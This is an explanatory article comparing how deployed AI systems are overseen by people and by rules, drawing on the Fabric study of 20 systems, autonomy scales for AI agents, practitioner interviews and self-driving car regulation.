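# How AI uses at different levels of autonomy are overseen, from regulation to ad-hoc practice

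## Levels of autonomy and kinds of oversight

An AI system's autonomy is how much it does or decides without a person taking part. A spam filter moves messages to a folder on its own, while a program that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Either may operate under a law, an industry standard, a company policy, or only one developer's sense of what seems safe. One might expect stricter rules where people check less. Testing this requires two scales, one for the part people play in each decision and one for the rules around the system.

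*Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle et al., 2025) offers such a pair. Fabric is a public repository of AI systems in active use, which the researchers compiled by interviewing practitioners and drawing each system's workflow with them. A workflow ends in a final output, which is the result that leaves the workflow and takes effect, such as a sent letter, a denied insurance claim or a risk report.

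### Who can change the final output

The first scale, the human oversight level, rests on whether a person can affect the final output, and by what means. The researchers expected three types of system: fully automated ones, ones where a person could edit the output, and ones where a person could only accept or reject it. The last two turned out to overlap, and in some workflows a person could also change the data behind an output and run the system again. Jorgensen and colleagues settled on four levels. From the least human oversight to the most, they are:

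- Autonomous AI: the AI's output is the final output, and no person can change it. One system analyses video of people over 65 doing prescribed exercises and gives them a risk report that nobody edits.
- Conditionally autonomous AI: the AI's output is final if it meets a set condition, and otherwise a person decides. An insurer's system denies a simple claim when its confidence in the denial is high, and an analyst decides the rest.
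- Human-approved AI: a person must accept the AI's output before it becomes final. A lender's system recommends a decision on a loan, and credit officers agree or refuse.
- Human-led AI: a person produces the final output and may draw on the AI's. A radiologist writes the report on a CT scan, using the system's findings where they seem right.

The scale measures oversight, so it runs opposite to autonomy, with autonomous AI at the bottom.

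The researchers illustrate their approach with a hypothetical social media platform that uses AI to find posts that break its rules. To compare the four levels, suppose the system flags 1,000 posts in a day and gives each a confidence score, with 700 scoring above a threshold of 0.95 and 300 below it.

The platform in the original example is conditionally autonomous. Its system removes 700 of the 1,000 posts by itself and sends the other 300 to a moderator. If the moderator approves 120 of those, they stay up, and the remaining 180 come down only if a second moderator agrees.

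Take the moderators away and this becomes autonomous AI. The platform might keep its threshold, removing the 700 and leaving the 300 up, or drop it and remove everything. People see no posts in either case. (The threshold by itself is a technical safeguard. It adds human oversight only if the posts below it reach a person.)

With human-approved AI, the number of posts moderators review rises to 1,000, because a moderator must approve every removal. The score can be used to order the queue but not to decide cases. With human-led AI, moderators also review 1,000 posts, but they read each post and decide what to do themselves, may write a warning to the user, and consult the score only if it helps.

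The threshold determines how many posts are removed without a moderator seeing them. The system might remove 950 at a threshold of 0.60 and only 200 at 0.99, yet both versions would count as conditionally autonomous. If the scores are accurate, so that 95 in 100 posts scoring 0.95 break the rules, up to about 35 of the 700 removals would be wrong, and no moderator would have seen them. The people who wrote those posts might appeal, but in Fabric an appeal counts as a rule around the system and does not raise the human oversight level, because it comes after the final output.

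A high level doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. At 30 seconds a post, 1,000 approvals take more than eight hours, and a hurried moderator may start approving posts without checking them. This is called nominal human review, where a person's sign-off rarely or never changes what the AI decided. The system would still count as human-approved AI, because the levels record what a person is able to do. Jorgensen and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and acknowledge that Fabric alone cannot show whether human oversight works.

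### Who sets the rules

The second scale covers institutional oversight, the rules and checks around a use. It has five steps, again from the least strict to the most:

- Ad-hoc practice: a safeguard that an individual developer or user chooses at their own discretion. The developer of a tool that writes feedback on students' quizzes decides which safety checks the feedback must pass.
- Organization best practice: a practice that an organization or one of its teams settles on. The insurer picks the confidence level above which its system may deny a claim.
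- Organization policy: a requirement that people in the organization must follow. A mental health triage tool cannot go live until a panel of people with lived experience approves it.
- Industry standard: a norm from within an industry or from an official standards body. A local government's chatbot follows accessibility standards, so that residents with impaired vision can use it.
- Regulation: rules enforceable by law. A system that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays falls under the law on radiation.

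One use can fall under several of these at once, and the researchers classify it by the strictest.

This scale ranks uses by how binding their rules are, so a use can reach the top through a law that has little to do with what the AI decides. Radiation law, for example, protects patients and staff during the scan. It would apply even if a doctor read the X-ray without software, and it does not limit how often the software may miss a tumour. Similarly, the chatbot's page can meet accessibility rules and still give a wrong answer.

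The order of the middle steps is also debatable. The AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes from an official standards body but is voluntary. A company policy that employees can be fired for breaking may well be more binding.

### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Engineers were classifying levels of automation decades before the first language-model chatbots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Murky water and delayed signals made these vehicles hard to steer by hand, and no robot of the time could do the work alone, so practical designs divided control between a person and a computer.

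The report became known for its scale of ten levels, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. On that scale, a computer that acts only if a person approves ranks below one that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Fabric's four levels don't include this distinction. Sheridan later said that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he had expected.

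A single scale of levels gives a whole system one number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The CT scan system, for instance, does much of the analysis and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist.

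They judged a design mainly by its effect on the people working with it, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They also considered the consequences of a bad decision, separately from the level of automation. People sometimes miss this distinction and treat "more autonomous" as meaning "more dangerous".

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea of levels to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names its five levels after the user's remaining role. In its running example, only the level of autonomy changes. The agent has the same model, tools (including a web browser and code execution) and computer at every level, and the user makes the same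 request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, divides the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plans and drafts but may be unable to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example when it needs a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

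From this Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, describe software in which the choice is close to literal. AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has a setting for human input with three values: "always", "terminate" and "never". On "always" the agent seeks a person's input after each step, and on "never" it does not wait for anyone. A developer can change that one word and leave the model alone. (Even on "always", the developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent carry on after a delay.)

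The argument seems right but incomplete, because capability still limits the choice. An approver is useful only if the agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to raise, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. The result of their proposed test for autonomy also depends on what the agent can do, as well as on how its developer designed it. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An agent designed never to ask for help would therefore not be rated level 5 if it kept failing alone.

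Level numbers also mean different things on different scales, so calling a product "level 4" tells readers very little unless the scale is named. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, distinguishes autonomy scales based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which the survey places in the first group, adapts the levels of driving automation. At its level 4, a system can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and a person maintains oversight outside them. At level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user acts as an approver.

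### Output, actions and risk

Suppose the level 5 agent, which is at the top of the scale for agents, writes its economics report with no help, and the user then uses the report as one source for a briefing. In Fabric's terms this use is human-led AI, because a person writes the document that takes effect. Both labels are correct, because the first describes how freely the agent acts while working and the second describes who controls the result. People use "autonomous" for either, and neither label describes how much harm a mistake would do.

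Four uses show how far the level of autonomy and the kind of oversight can diverge. The exercise report and the CT scan system are from Fabric. The calculator agent is from Feng and colleagues, who imagine an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision, with only a calculator as a tool. The payment agent is hypothetical.

| Use | Can a person change the output before it takes effect? | What the system does by itself | Harm from a serious mistake |
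|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise risk report | No | Issues the report | Moderate: a frail person may get false reassurance |
| Calculator agent | No | Calculates | Usually small |
| Agent that pays invoices unprompted | No | Moves money | Depends on the sums |
| CT scan system | Yes, a radiologist writes the report | Flags anomalies and scores urgency | Severe: a missed or late diagnosis |

Even the exercise report involves some human checking. One AI model produces an animation of the person's movements, and a physiotherapist looks at it and can ask for a new recording if the quality is poor. A second model then writes the report, which nobody checks. Jorgensen and colleagues class the use as autonomous because the physiotherapist has no say over the report that reaches the patient.

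The CT scan system is the reverse case. A radiologist controls the report, but the system also gives each scan a priority score, and radiologists read the high-risk scans first. If nobody reviews that order, a patient whose scan is scored too low waits longer, however carefully the radiologist eventually reads it. A human therefore leads the diagnosis, but the system is fairly autonomous in setting the order in which patients' scans are read.

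An agent's freedom to make payments and the damage it could do can vary independently. Two agents may both pay invoices without asking, but one limited to invoices under 20 dollars can do far less damage than one with no limit. Cihon and colleagues count both freedom and potential damage as parts of autonomy but score them separately. Their impact category covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach. Their oversight category covers, among other things, how often the agent consults a person and how well people can see what it is doing. An agent that can run any code scores high on actions even if someone approves every step.

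Requiring a user's approval may also reduce risk less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn revenue on its own with a level 4 agent that needs its user's approval to do so. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only one approval. A safety test based only on what an agent completes alone would still rate the level 4 agent as safer.

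Rules can target an AI system's autonomy, the harm it could cause, or the field in which it is used. Requiring a person to sign off on each payment reduces an agent's freedom to act, while capping the amount reduces the possible loss without restricting that freedom. A law for medicine or lending, written because mistakes there can be serious, can cover both autonomous and human-led uses. So when an autonomous system is strictly regulated, its autonomy may not be the reason.

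## Twenty deployed systems and who oversees them

Public databases of AI incidents record what went wrong with a system, but rarely who was supposed to be checking it. Jorgensen and colleagues compiled Fabric to document how AI systems are overseen in everyday use. Over five months they sent more than 80 invitations, plus others through institutional mailing lists, and gathered 20 AI systems in active use.

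Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. In most, one researcher asked questions while a second drew the workflow as a flowchart, which the practitioner corrected on the spot. The questions covered who makes the final decision and whether users can edit or override the system's output. The team then wrote a summary of each use and asked the practitioner to approve it. The drawing also helped some practitioners realize, midway through the interview, that their system contained more than one AI model.

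Public bodies account for 12 of the 20 uses, private companies for six and civil society groups for two. Eight uses are in health. Eleven rely on language models, and the other nine include computer vision models and simple rule-based programs, because the researchers defined AI broadly.

### One system from each level

The physio-risk reporter is an autonomous system that assesses people over 65 with limited mobility. Each person performs 12 exercises in front of a camera, with a physiotherapist present, and may redo an exercise up to three times. The report includes a risk score calculated by a rule-based model. The person can share the report with carers and return for a new assessment.

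This use has three safeguards: the person can redo an exercise (organization best practice), a physiotherapist is present (organization policy), and data protection law applies (regulation). None of them tests whether the risk score is right. The only risk listed in Fabric's entry is that someone might get hurt or tired while exercising. The use reaches the top of the institutional scale because of data protection law, which mainly governs how the company handles the person's data.

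The car insurance claims classifier is conditionally autonomous. It summarizes simple claims, and complex ones bypass it. It can deny a claim without a person when it is confident, but it cannot approve one on its own. The insurer has a reason to set the confidence threshold low, since an automatic denial saves an analyst's time and the payout. Customers can appeal, and consumer protection law applies.

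The credit lending classifier is human-approved AI, and the lender's staff make every decision. The system bases its recommendation on the loan application, the lender's records and an outside credit report, and shows how much each input contributed. How many credit officers review a case depends on factors such as the size of the loan. Lending rules, consumer protection law and data protection law all apply. The system may carry over bias from past lending, and officers may rely on it too much in borderline cases.

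The writing assistant is human-led AI. A user asks for help with a text, the system suggests wording, and the user accepts or rejects each suggestion until the document is finished. The organization got the system and its filters for sensitive content from an outside provider, and chose the least restrictive filter setting. That choice is the only safeguard listed in the entry, so the use counts as ad-hoc practice.

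The lender's credit officers can stop every wrong recommendation, and three kinds of law still apply to their work. Only one kind applies to the physiotherapy company's report, even though nobody can correct it.

### All four autonomous uses fall under regulation

Besides the physio-risk reporter, Fabric has three autonomous uses. A mental health triage tool turns a patient's intake forms into a preliminary report. A kit for carers checks measurements such as pulse and blood pressure and scores the risk that the person in their care will deteriorate. The third tool blurs people in photographs of public places.

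All four fall under regulation. Jorgensen and colleagues call this notable because regulation suggests that these uses may be riskier than others, yet they have the least human oversight.

Most of the practitioners could name the laws and industry standards of their own field but no best-practice guidelines for governing AI. The researchers suggest that either the guidelines do not exist or organizations fail to tell their staff about them. Some practitioners said that their organization started on AI governance only after building the system, as happened with the local government chatbot. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research with practitioners, reports that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and policies for responsible AI but still fall short in tailoring them to particular products and fields.

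Whether four out of four is remarkable depends on the other 16 uses. In the appendix, Jorgensen and colleagues label each safeguard by type, so a reader can sort all 20 uses by their strictest one:

| Human oversight level | Ad-hoc practice | Organization best practice | Organization policy | Industry standard | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI (4 uses) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
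| Conditionally autonomous AI (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Human-approved AI (5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Human-led AI (7) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Among these systems, rules don't consistently tighten as people step back. The share of regulated uses falls from 100% in the top row to 50% and then 40%, but rises to 71% in the bottom row, human-led AI, where people have the most control.

Chance could also explain why all four autonomous uses in the top row are regulated. If 13 "regulated" labels were assigned at random to the 20 uses, the probability that all four autonomous uses would get one is 13/20 × 12/19 × 11/18 × 10/17, or about 0.15 (Fisher's exact test, one-sided; the two-sided p-value is about 0.25).

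That doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant, because the sample is too small for this test to settle the question. Of the 20 uses, 13 are regulated and only four are autonomous. The strongest result the test could have found is that all four autonomous uses are regulated, and even that gives a p-value of 0.15.

### The split by domain

Sorting the same uses by domain gives a much cleaner pattern:

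| Domain | Uses | Under regulation | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Public services | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-domain | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Regulation covers all 13 uses in health, finance and public services, and none of the seven in other domains. All four autonomous uses are in health or public services, where the human-led uses are also regulated. Because no two uses in the same domain differ in whether they are regulated, Fabric cannot show whether autonomy affects regulation independently of domain.

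This grouping was made after the fact, and someone who tries enough ways of sorting 20 cases will probably find one that splits them neatly. But a rough check suggests that luck isn't the main explanation here. Of the 77,520 ways to pick 13 uses out of 20, only three would leave every domain either wholly regulated or wholly unregulated.

But that calculation assumes the uses are independent and takes the domain labels as given, and both assumptions are shaky. Two of the three human rights uses extract information from documents and have nearly identical safeguards, so they may come from the same organization. The third is a chatbot that answers questions about family courts, which is much the same job as that of the local government chatbot the researchers put under public services. Moving it there would change the split to 13 of 14 against none of six, which is still lopsided.

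The kinds of law involved also suggest that regulation depends more on the domain, or at least the data, than on autonomy. Data protection law appears in 11 of the 13 regulated entries, and it applies because an organization handles personal data, whether or not a person checks what the AI does with it. The two exceptions are the insurance classifier, which is covered by consumer protection law, and a system that selects settings for medical imaging, which is covered by rules on radiation, equipment, staff qualifications and patient consent.

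Data protection is the only regulation listed for the physio-risk reporter and the CT scan system. If data protection were excluded, regulation would cover three of the four autonomous uses and four of the seven human-led ones.

Some data protection laws add duties for fully automated decisions, so the two explanations can overlap. But the only rule in the appendix whose name refers to automated decisions is a transparency rule for a call centre assistant, which is conditionally autonomous. The closest equivalent among the four autonomous uses is the public register of algorithms that includes the image-blurring tool.

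### A statement that doesn't match the appendix

Jorgensen and colleagues also write that every conditionally autonomous use except the insurance classifier follows only ad-hoc practice. If true, this would be a second major finding, because oversight would drop from the top of the scale to the bottom as soon as a person could take over some of the decisions.

The appendix doesn't support this. Of the three remaining conditionally autonomous uses, only the tool that gives students feedback on quizzes has nothing stricter than ad-hoc practice. OriginTrail, a system whose AI agents turn documents into linked data for a person or another agent to approve, has an organization policy of publishing its code. The call centre assistant is subject to three kinds of regulation: data protection, risk assessment and the transparency rule.

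The main text also contradicts the statement. In an earlier passage, Jorgensen and colleagues count just two uses with only ad-hoc practices, the student feedback tool and the writing assistant, and the writing assistant is human-led. They omit the appendix from the version published at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society but repeat the statement there.

The statement may refer only to the check that decides when a person takes over. That would fit OriginTrail, where users verify the data informally, but the call centre's entry contains no ad-hoc practice. The statement is probably a mistake, and the appendix is more reliable.

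Some safeguards are also classified differently in the main text and the appendix. The insurer's confidence threshold is organization best practice in one and organization policy in the other, and the accessibility rules for the local government chatbot change from industry standard to regulation. Neither difference affects the two tables, because another regulation covers each use. For the chatbot, that regulation is data protection law. If data protection law didn't count and the accessibility rules were only an industry standard, regulation would cover three of the seven human-led uses instead of four.

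### How far to trust the labels

The mental health tool is the least convincing of the four uses labelled autonomous, because a healthcare provider reviews its report with the patient. The label is right if the report is the final output, since nobody changes it, but if the final output is the provider's assessment of the patient, the tool only assists, much as the CT scan system assists a radiologist. It is similarly unclear whether the carers' kit is autonomous, since the carer sees the risk score and then decides whether to call for medical help.

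The researchers class the family court and local government chatbots as human-led because a user can keep asking, leave, or turn to a member of staff. But no member of staff reads an answer before the user does. The person in charge is a member of the public who came for information and may not be able to tell that an answer about custody is wrong. The call centre assistant does a similar job by phone, but is classed as conditionally autonomous.

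Another doubtful case is a clinical triage tool for family doctors' practices, which the researchers class as human-approved. A patient fills in an online form, and the system works out how urgent the case is and offers suitable appointments without involving reception staff. The entry does not describe a clinician approving the urgency rating before appointments are offered.

The main finding can depend on how these systems are classified. The family court chatbot has industry standards but no regulation. If it were classified as autonomous because no one checks its answers, regulation would cover four of five autonomous uses instead of all four. If the mental health tool were also reclassified as human-led AI, regulation would cover three of four.

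The sample is skewed. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks, research partnerships and Slack channels, then through referrals. The team included people from the bank NatWest, the human rights group HURIDOCS and a regional health innovation body, which may help explain why health and human rights feature heavily. People who agree to spend 45 minutes discussing how they govern an AI system also probably have some governance in place.

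The researchers could not verify what practitioners told them, and they acknowledge that organizations like to appear compliant. They asked less about institutional oversight in the early interviews than in later ones, and when they went back to practitioners to fill the gaps, they got varying amounts of detail. An entry that lists no regulation may therefore mean that no law applied or that nobody mentioned one.

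The study's totals suggest that practitioners did leave some laws unmentioned. Fourteen of the 20 uses handle personal or sensitive data, but only 11 entries include data protection law, so at least three of those 14 uses have entries that omit it. The insurance and imaging systems are almost certainly among them, and the student feedback tool or the family court chatbot may be too. If data protection law does cover the feedback tool and the chatbot, the neat split by domain partly reflects what practitioners thought to mention.

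### What practitioners report elsewhere

Other interview studies have asked organizations more directly how they decide what an AI system may do alone. The business research group IMA India spoke to leaders at ten organizations in finance, pharmaceuticals, logistics, media and agrochemicals. It found that they automated more where mistakes were minor and reversible, and kept people involved where mistakes could have legal, financial or safety consequences.

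An agrochemical company has a person check the AI's demand forecast before it orders production, because a bad production run wastes raw materials and can miss a growing season. The head of a pharmaceutical company refused to rely on AI for regulatory submissions.

Within health, Fabric looks broadly consistent with what IMA India found. Most of Fabric's autonomous uses are in health, but health covers tasks with very different stakes. The imaging system sets radiation doses, which in extreme cases could cause cancer or death, and a radiographer checks its settings. Radiologists write the reports on X-rays and CT scans. The autonomous uses produce a physiotherapy report, a summary of intake forms and a deterioration score. The match isn't perfect, because a wrong deterioration score could be serious.

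HSBC India fully automates fraud detection and screening for money laundering, where it has long used machine learning, but requires a person to review everything generative AI produces. The bank says generative AI can be fluent, plausible and wrong, which it considers too risky in banking. Both uses fall under the same financial regulators, so being in a regulated field evidently doesn't determine how autonomous a system will be.

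These decisions also depend on factors other than cost. IMA India also describes a logistics company that runs more than 30 agents in North American surface transport but leaves most international freight to people. Regulations vary more in international freight, but the data are also less uniform, so a system built for one region doesn't work in the next. It is hard to say how much of the difference in automation comes from regulation.

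For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a study of organizations that build software with generative AI or put it into their products, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Organizations in safety-critical and regulated fields mostly took their rules from outside and deliberately limited what AI could do. A practitioner in defence described national law that requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. Companies that sell software services had no such regulator and wrote their own rules. They let agents do much of the coding but generally gave AI little authority in the finished products.

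In the study by Bosch and colleagues, stricter outside rules tend to go with less autonomy, whereas all the autonomous uses in Fabric are regulated. The two findings can both be true, because most of Fabric's regulated uses (nine of 13) are not autonomous and the studies cover different technology. Bosch and colleagues asked about generative AI in software, while at least two of Fabric's four autonomous uses, the physio-risk reporter and the image-blurring tool, do narrower work without a chatbot.

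Public bodies usually inherit strict oversight, but one national government's digital platform was an exception. It serves millions of citizens, and about 94% of its development staff use generative AI daily. Agents help write requirements, code and tests, and analyse legal documents. The practitioner who leads the platform said the organization had no AI policies and compared it to the "wild west". The team had made its own rule that the language model must never receive raw personal data. The platform might still count as regulated on Fabric's scale if a general data protection law applied, even though no law governed how its staff used AI.

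A similar gap exists in finance, even though the industry is heavily regulated. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examines regulatory filings by 100 of the largest US money managers. Seventy-five disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those disclosed a formal AI governance policy. Some of the other 51 may have policies they didn't disclose.

In software engineering, *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. It rates each company from 0 to 5 by the highest level it had reached in regular production. Seven companies were at level 1, where staff use AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents do bounded tasks such as code review, and one was at level 3, where several agents work together under human direction. None had reached level 4 or 5, where agents build complete software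 from a general request or maintain it by themselves.

Safety regulation kept one level 2 company from putting into production an experimental group of agents that assess the risks of malfunctions. Tools for safety-related work need documented limits on how they behave, which the company could not supply because the agents' output varies from run to run. But regulation can't be the only reason that none of the 12 companies reported the top two levels, because they worked under a range of regulatory conditions. Scattered documentation and unfamiliar in-house code also got in the way.

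Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found similar caution, with little reference to law. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams said they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less damage there and colleagues are on hand to check. These figures are a year old, and the field has changed quickly since.

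Comparisons between such studies are rough. IMA India noticed that companies use "human in the loop" both for a person who reviews every output and for one who is available but rarely called on, so two firms can give the same answer in an interview and run very different systems.

### Three explanations to test

Jorgensen and colleagues end with a questionnaire for teams planning an AI system. Five yes-or-no questions help a team identify the system's level of human oversight, such as whether the system can ever act without a person. Three more help the team choose the level of institutional oversight, using risk categories from the EU AI Act. A use that could seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or access to essential services should have the strictest institutional oversight. An internal chatbot needs at most the middle levels unless a specific regulation applies. For a minimal-risk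 use, ad-hoc or best practices may be enough.

The researchers say that the human oversight level should also influence the choice. None of the three risk questions asks about it, however, so a team that removes its last human reviewer would get the same advice as before. Whether real rules work the same way is the open question, and Fabric's four regulated autonomous uses fit at least three answers:

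- Autonomy triggers rules. Lawmakers or organizations tighten oversight because no person checks the output. Removing a reviewer should then bring new duties, and of two similar uses in the same field, the more autonomous one should face stricter rules.
- The domain triggers rules regardless of autonomy. Hospitals, banks and public bodies come under the laws of their field whatever tools they use. Human-led and autonomous uses in one field should then face much the same rules.
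- Risky uses become autonomous only where a regulator has allowed it. Permission should then come before autonomy, and similar uses without permission should still have a person in charge.

Fabric's data fit the domain explanation best, with the reservations above about labels and missing laws. They don't rule out the idea that autonomy triggers rules, because the collection has no autonomous uses in domains with little regulation, where that idea could be tested.

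The entries contain even less information about whether regulators permitted each system's level of autonomy. Those for the mental health tool and the carers' kit both list medical device rules, which might have involved a regulator's approval. But so does the entry for the human-approved triage tool for family doctors, and the entries don't record whether a regulator considered how autonomous each system was. Fabric also includes only systems in active use. If a regulator had refused to let a company remove its human reviewer, Fabric would list the system as human-approved or leave it out, without showing the refusal.

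More than one explanation may be true at once, because a law can cover a whole field, require approval for certain products in it, and make approval harder to get when no person checks the result. Separating these effects requires checking whether the rules mention autonomy and whether permission came first, which a count of regulated uses doesn't show.

The interviews by IMA India also suggest an alternative to the permission explanation. Companies may keep people in charge of risky work because mistakes are expensive, whatever regulators allow. A company that wanted to remove the human but had to wait for approval would be evidence that permission matters, while one that kept the human despite having approval would suggest that its own caution set the limit.

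## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Fabric's 20 uses could not show whether taking a person out of a decision brings stricter rules. Cars allow a closer comparison, because the same model can drive the same street with a driver watching or with nobody in the driver's seat. In California, the driving system needs no permit if a driver is watching, but a company that wants to carry paying passengers with the driver's seat empty needs permits from two agencies.

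### Six levels and the line between them

The usual scale comes from an engineering standards body, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Better known as J3016, it has six levels:

- Level 0: the car gives warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system steers or controls speed, but not both.
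- Level 2: the system does both, and the driver supervises constantly.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving under set conditions and never needs a person to take over. If something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop.
- Level 5: the system does all the driving under all conditions.

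Engineers call the set conditions an operational design domain. It can include particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day.

The most important distinction for regulators is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. The levels describe features rather than vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for some trips and a Level 4 feature for others.

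CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in who acts as the fallback. When a Level 3 system malfunctions or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it hands control back to a person. Until then, that person can look away from the road but can't go to sleep.

On Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, a Level 2 car counts as a machine that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. The driver doesn't approve each lane change. At 65 miles an hour the car covers about 95 feet a second, so the driver may have to veto an action very quickly.

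### The permits a company needs in California

J3016 is voluntary, but California has written its levels into binding rules. The state counts a car as autonomous if its technology can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. This definition includes Level 3 cars, even though someone sits in the driver's seat, and excludes Level 2 cars, however capable they are.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Under the rules as they stand in late 2026, a company that wants to run an ordinary-sized robotaxi goes through these steps:

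1. It gets a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, and tests for 50,000 miles.
2. It gets a second DMV permit to test with no driver, and tests for another 50,000 miles. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the same mileage for both phases, and ten times as much for heavy trucks.
3. It applies for a DMV deployment permit, with evidence that the vehicle is safe and that the company can pay for damage it causes.
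4. It gets a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine companies hold.
5. It joins the CPUC's driverless deployment program, which allows it to charge fares. It must submit a plan for protecting passengers, and the commissioners vote on the application.

Before the last step, a company can carry passengers free of charge through CPUC pilot programs, either with or without a safety driver. Nuro, a robotaxi developer, is partway through the steps. Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* describes it as holding one permit to test empty cars without a driver and another to carry passengers with a driver, but neither allows paid rides.

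For the third step, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to use. It must cover malfunctions, the limits of the design, the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The company also certifies that its cars cannot drive autonomously outside their approved conditions.

Some of the data depend on the level of automation. Applicants at Level 3 report failures of the driving system over the previous year, while those at Levels 4 and 5 report the times a car became stuck. This makes sense because someone in a Level 3 car can take over when the system fails, but a driverless car may block the road until help arrives.

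Approval covers only the conditions in the application. To add new ones, a company normally needs another 25,000 test miles, an updated safety case and the agreement of both the DMV and the CPUC. In 2025, the DMV agreed to let Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, expand to Sacramento, much of Southern California and the rest of the Bay Area (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo filed its request with the CPUC on 28 January 2026, and the CPUC approved it six and a half months later, on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

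Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reports that the second agency's commissioners voted 5–0 to drop their own approval step for airport rides, though the airport must still agree.

California's system fits two of the three explanations for Fabric's regulated autonomous uses. Autonomy triggers the rules, because the definition depends on whether a person has to watch. Permission also comes before autonomy at each stage, since a company keeps its safety driver until it gets the next permit.

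### Driver assistance in the United States and Europe

Under US federal law, by contrast, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and no agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a defect afterwards and order a recall. A company can therefore release a Level 2 system, or change it with a software update, without prior federal approval.

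Driverless cars also need no prior approval at the federal level, provided they have the equipment that federal standards require. Prior approval comes from the states, and not all of them have a strict process. Arizona has mostly relied on written statements from the companies, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without going through steps like California's.

In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a model. The authority tests a sample vehicle and audits the maker's documents. Since September 2024, United Nations Regulation No. 171 has set requirements for Level 2 systems. The car must check whether the driver is paying attention, escalate its warnings if the driver is not, and eventually stop. A separate regulation, No. 157, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane.

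Europe therefore requires prior approval whether or not a person supervises the system, much as it does for brakes and headlights. That fits the explanation that the domain triggers the rules. The level of autonomy still affects what the authority examines. For a Level 2 system, it examines how well the car keeps its driver attentive, and for a Level 3 system, whether the car can cope until a person takes over.

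California may also change where it draws the line. CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking in August 2025 that includes driver assistance and privately owned autonomous cars, as far as they concern passenger services.

### Britain moves responsibility to a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible if a car runs a red light while driving itself, before such cars go on general sale. The government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with no person monitoring it. Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

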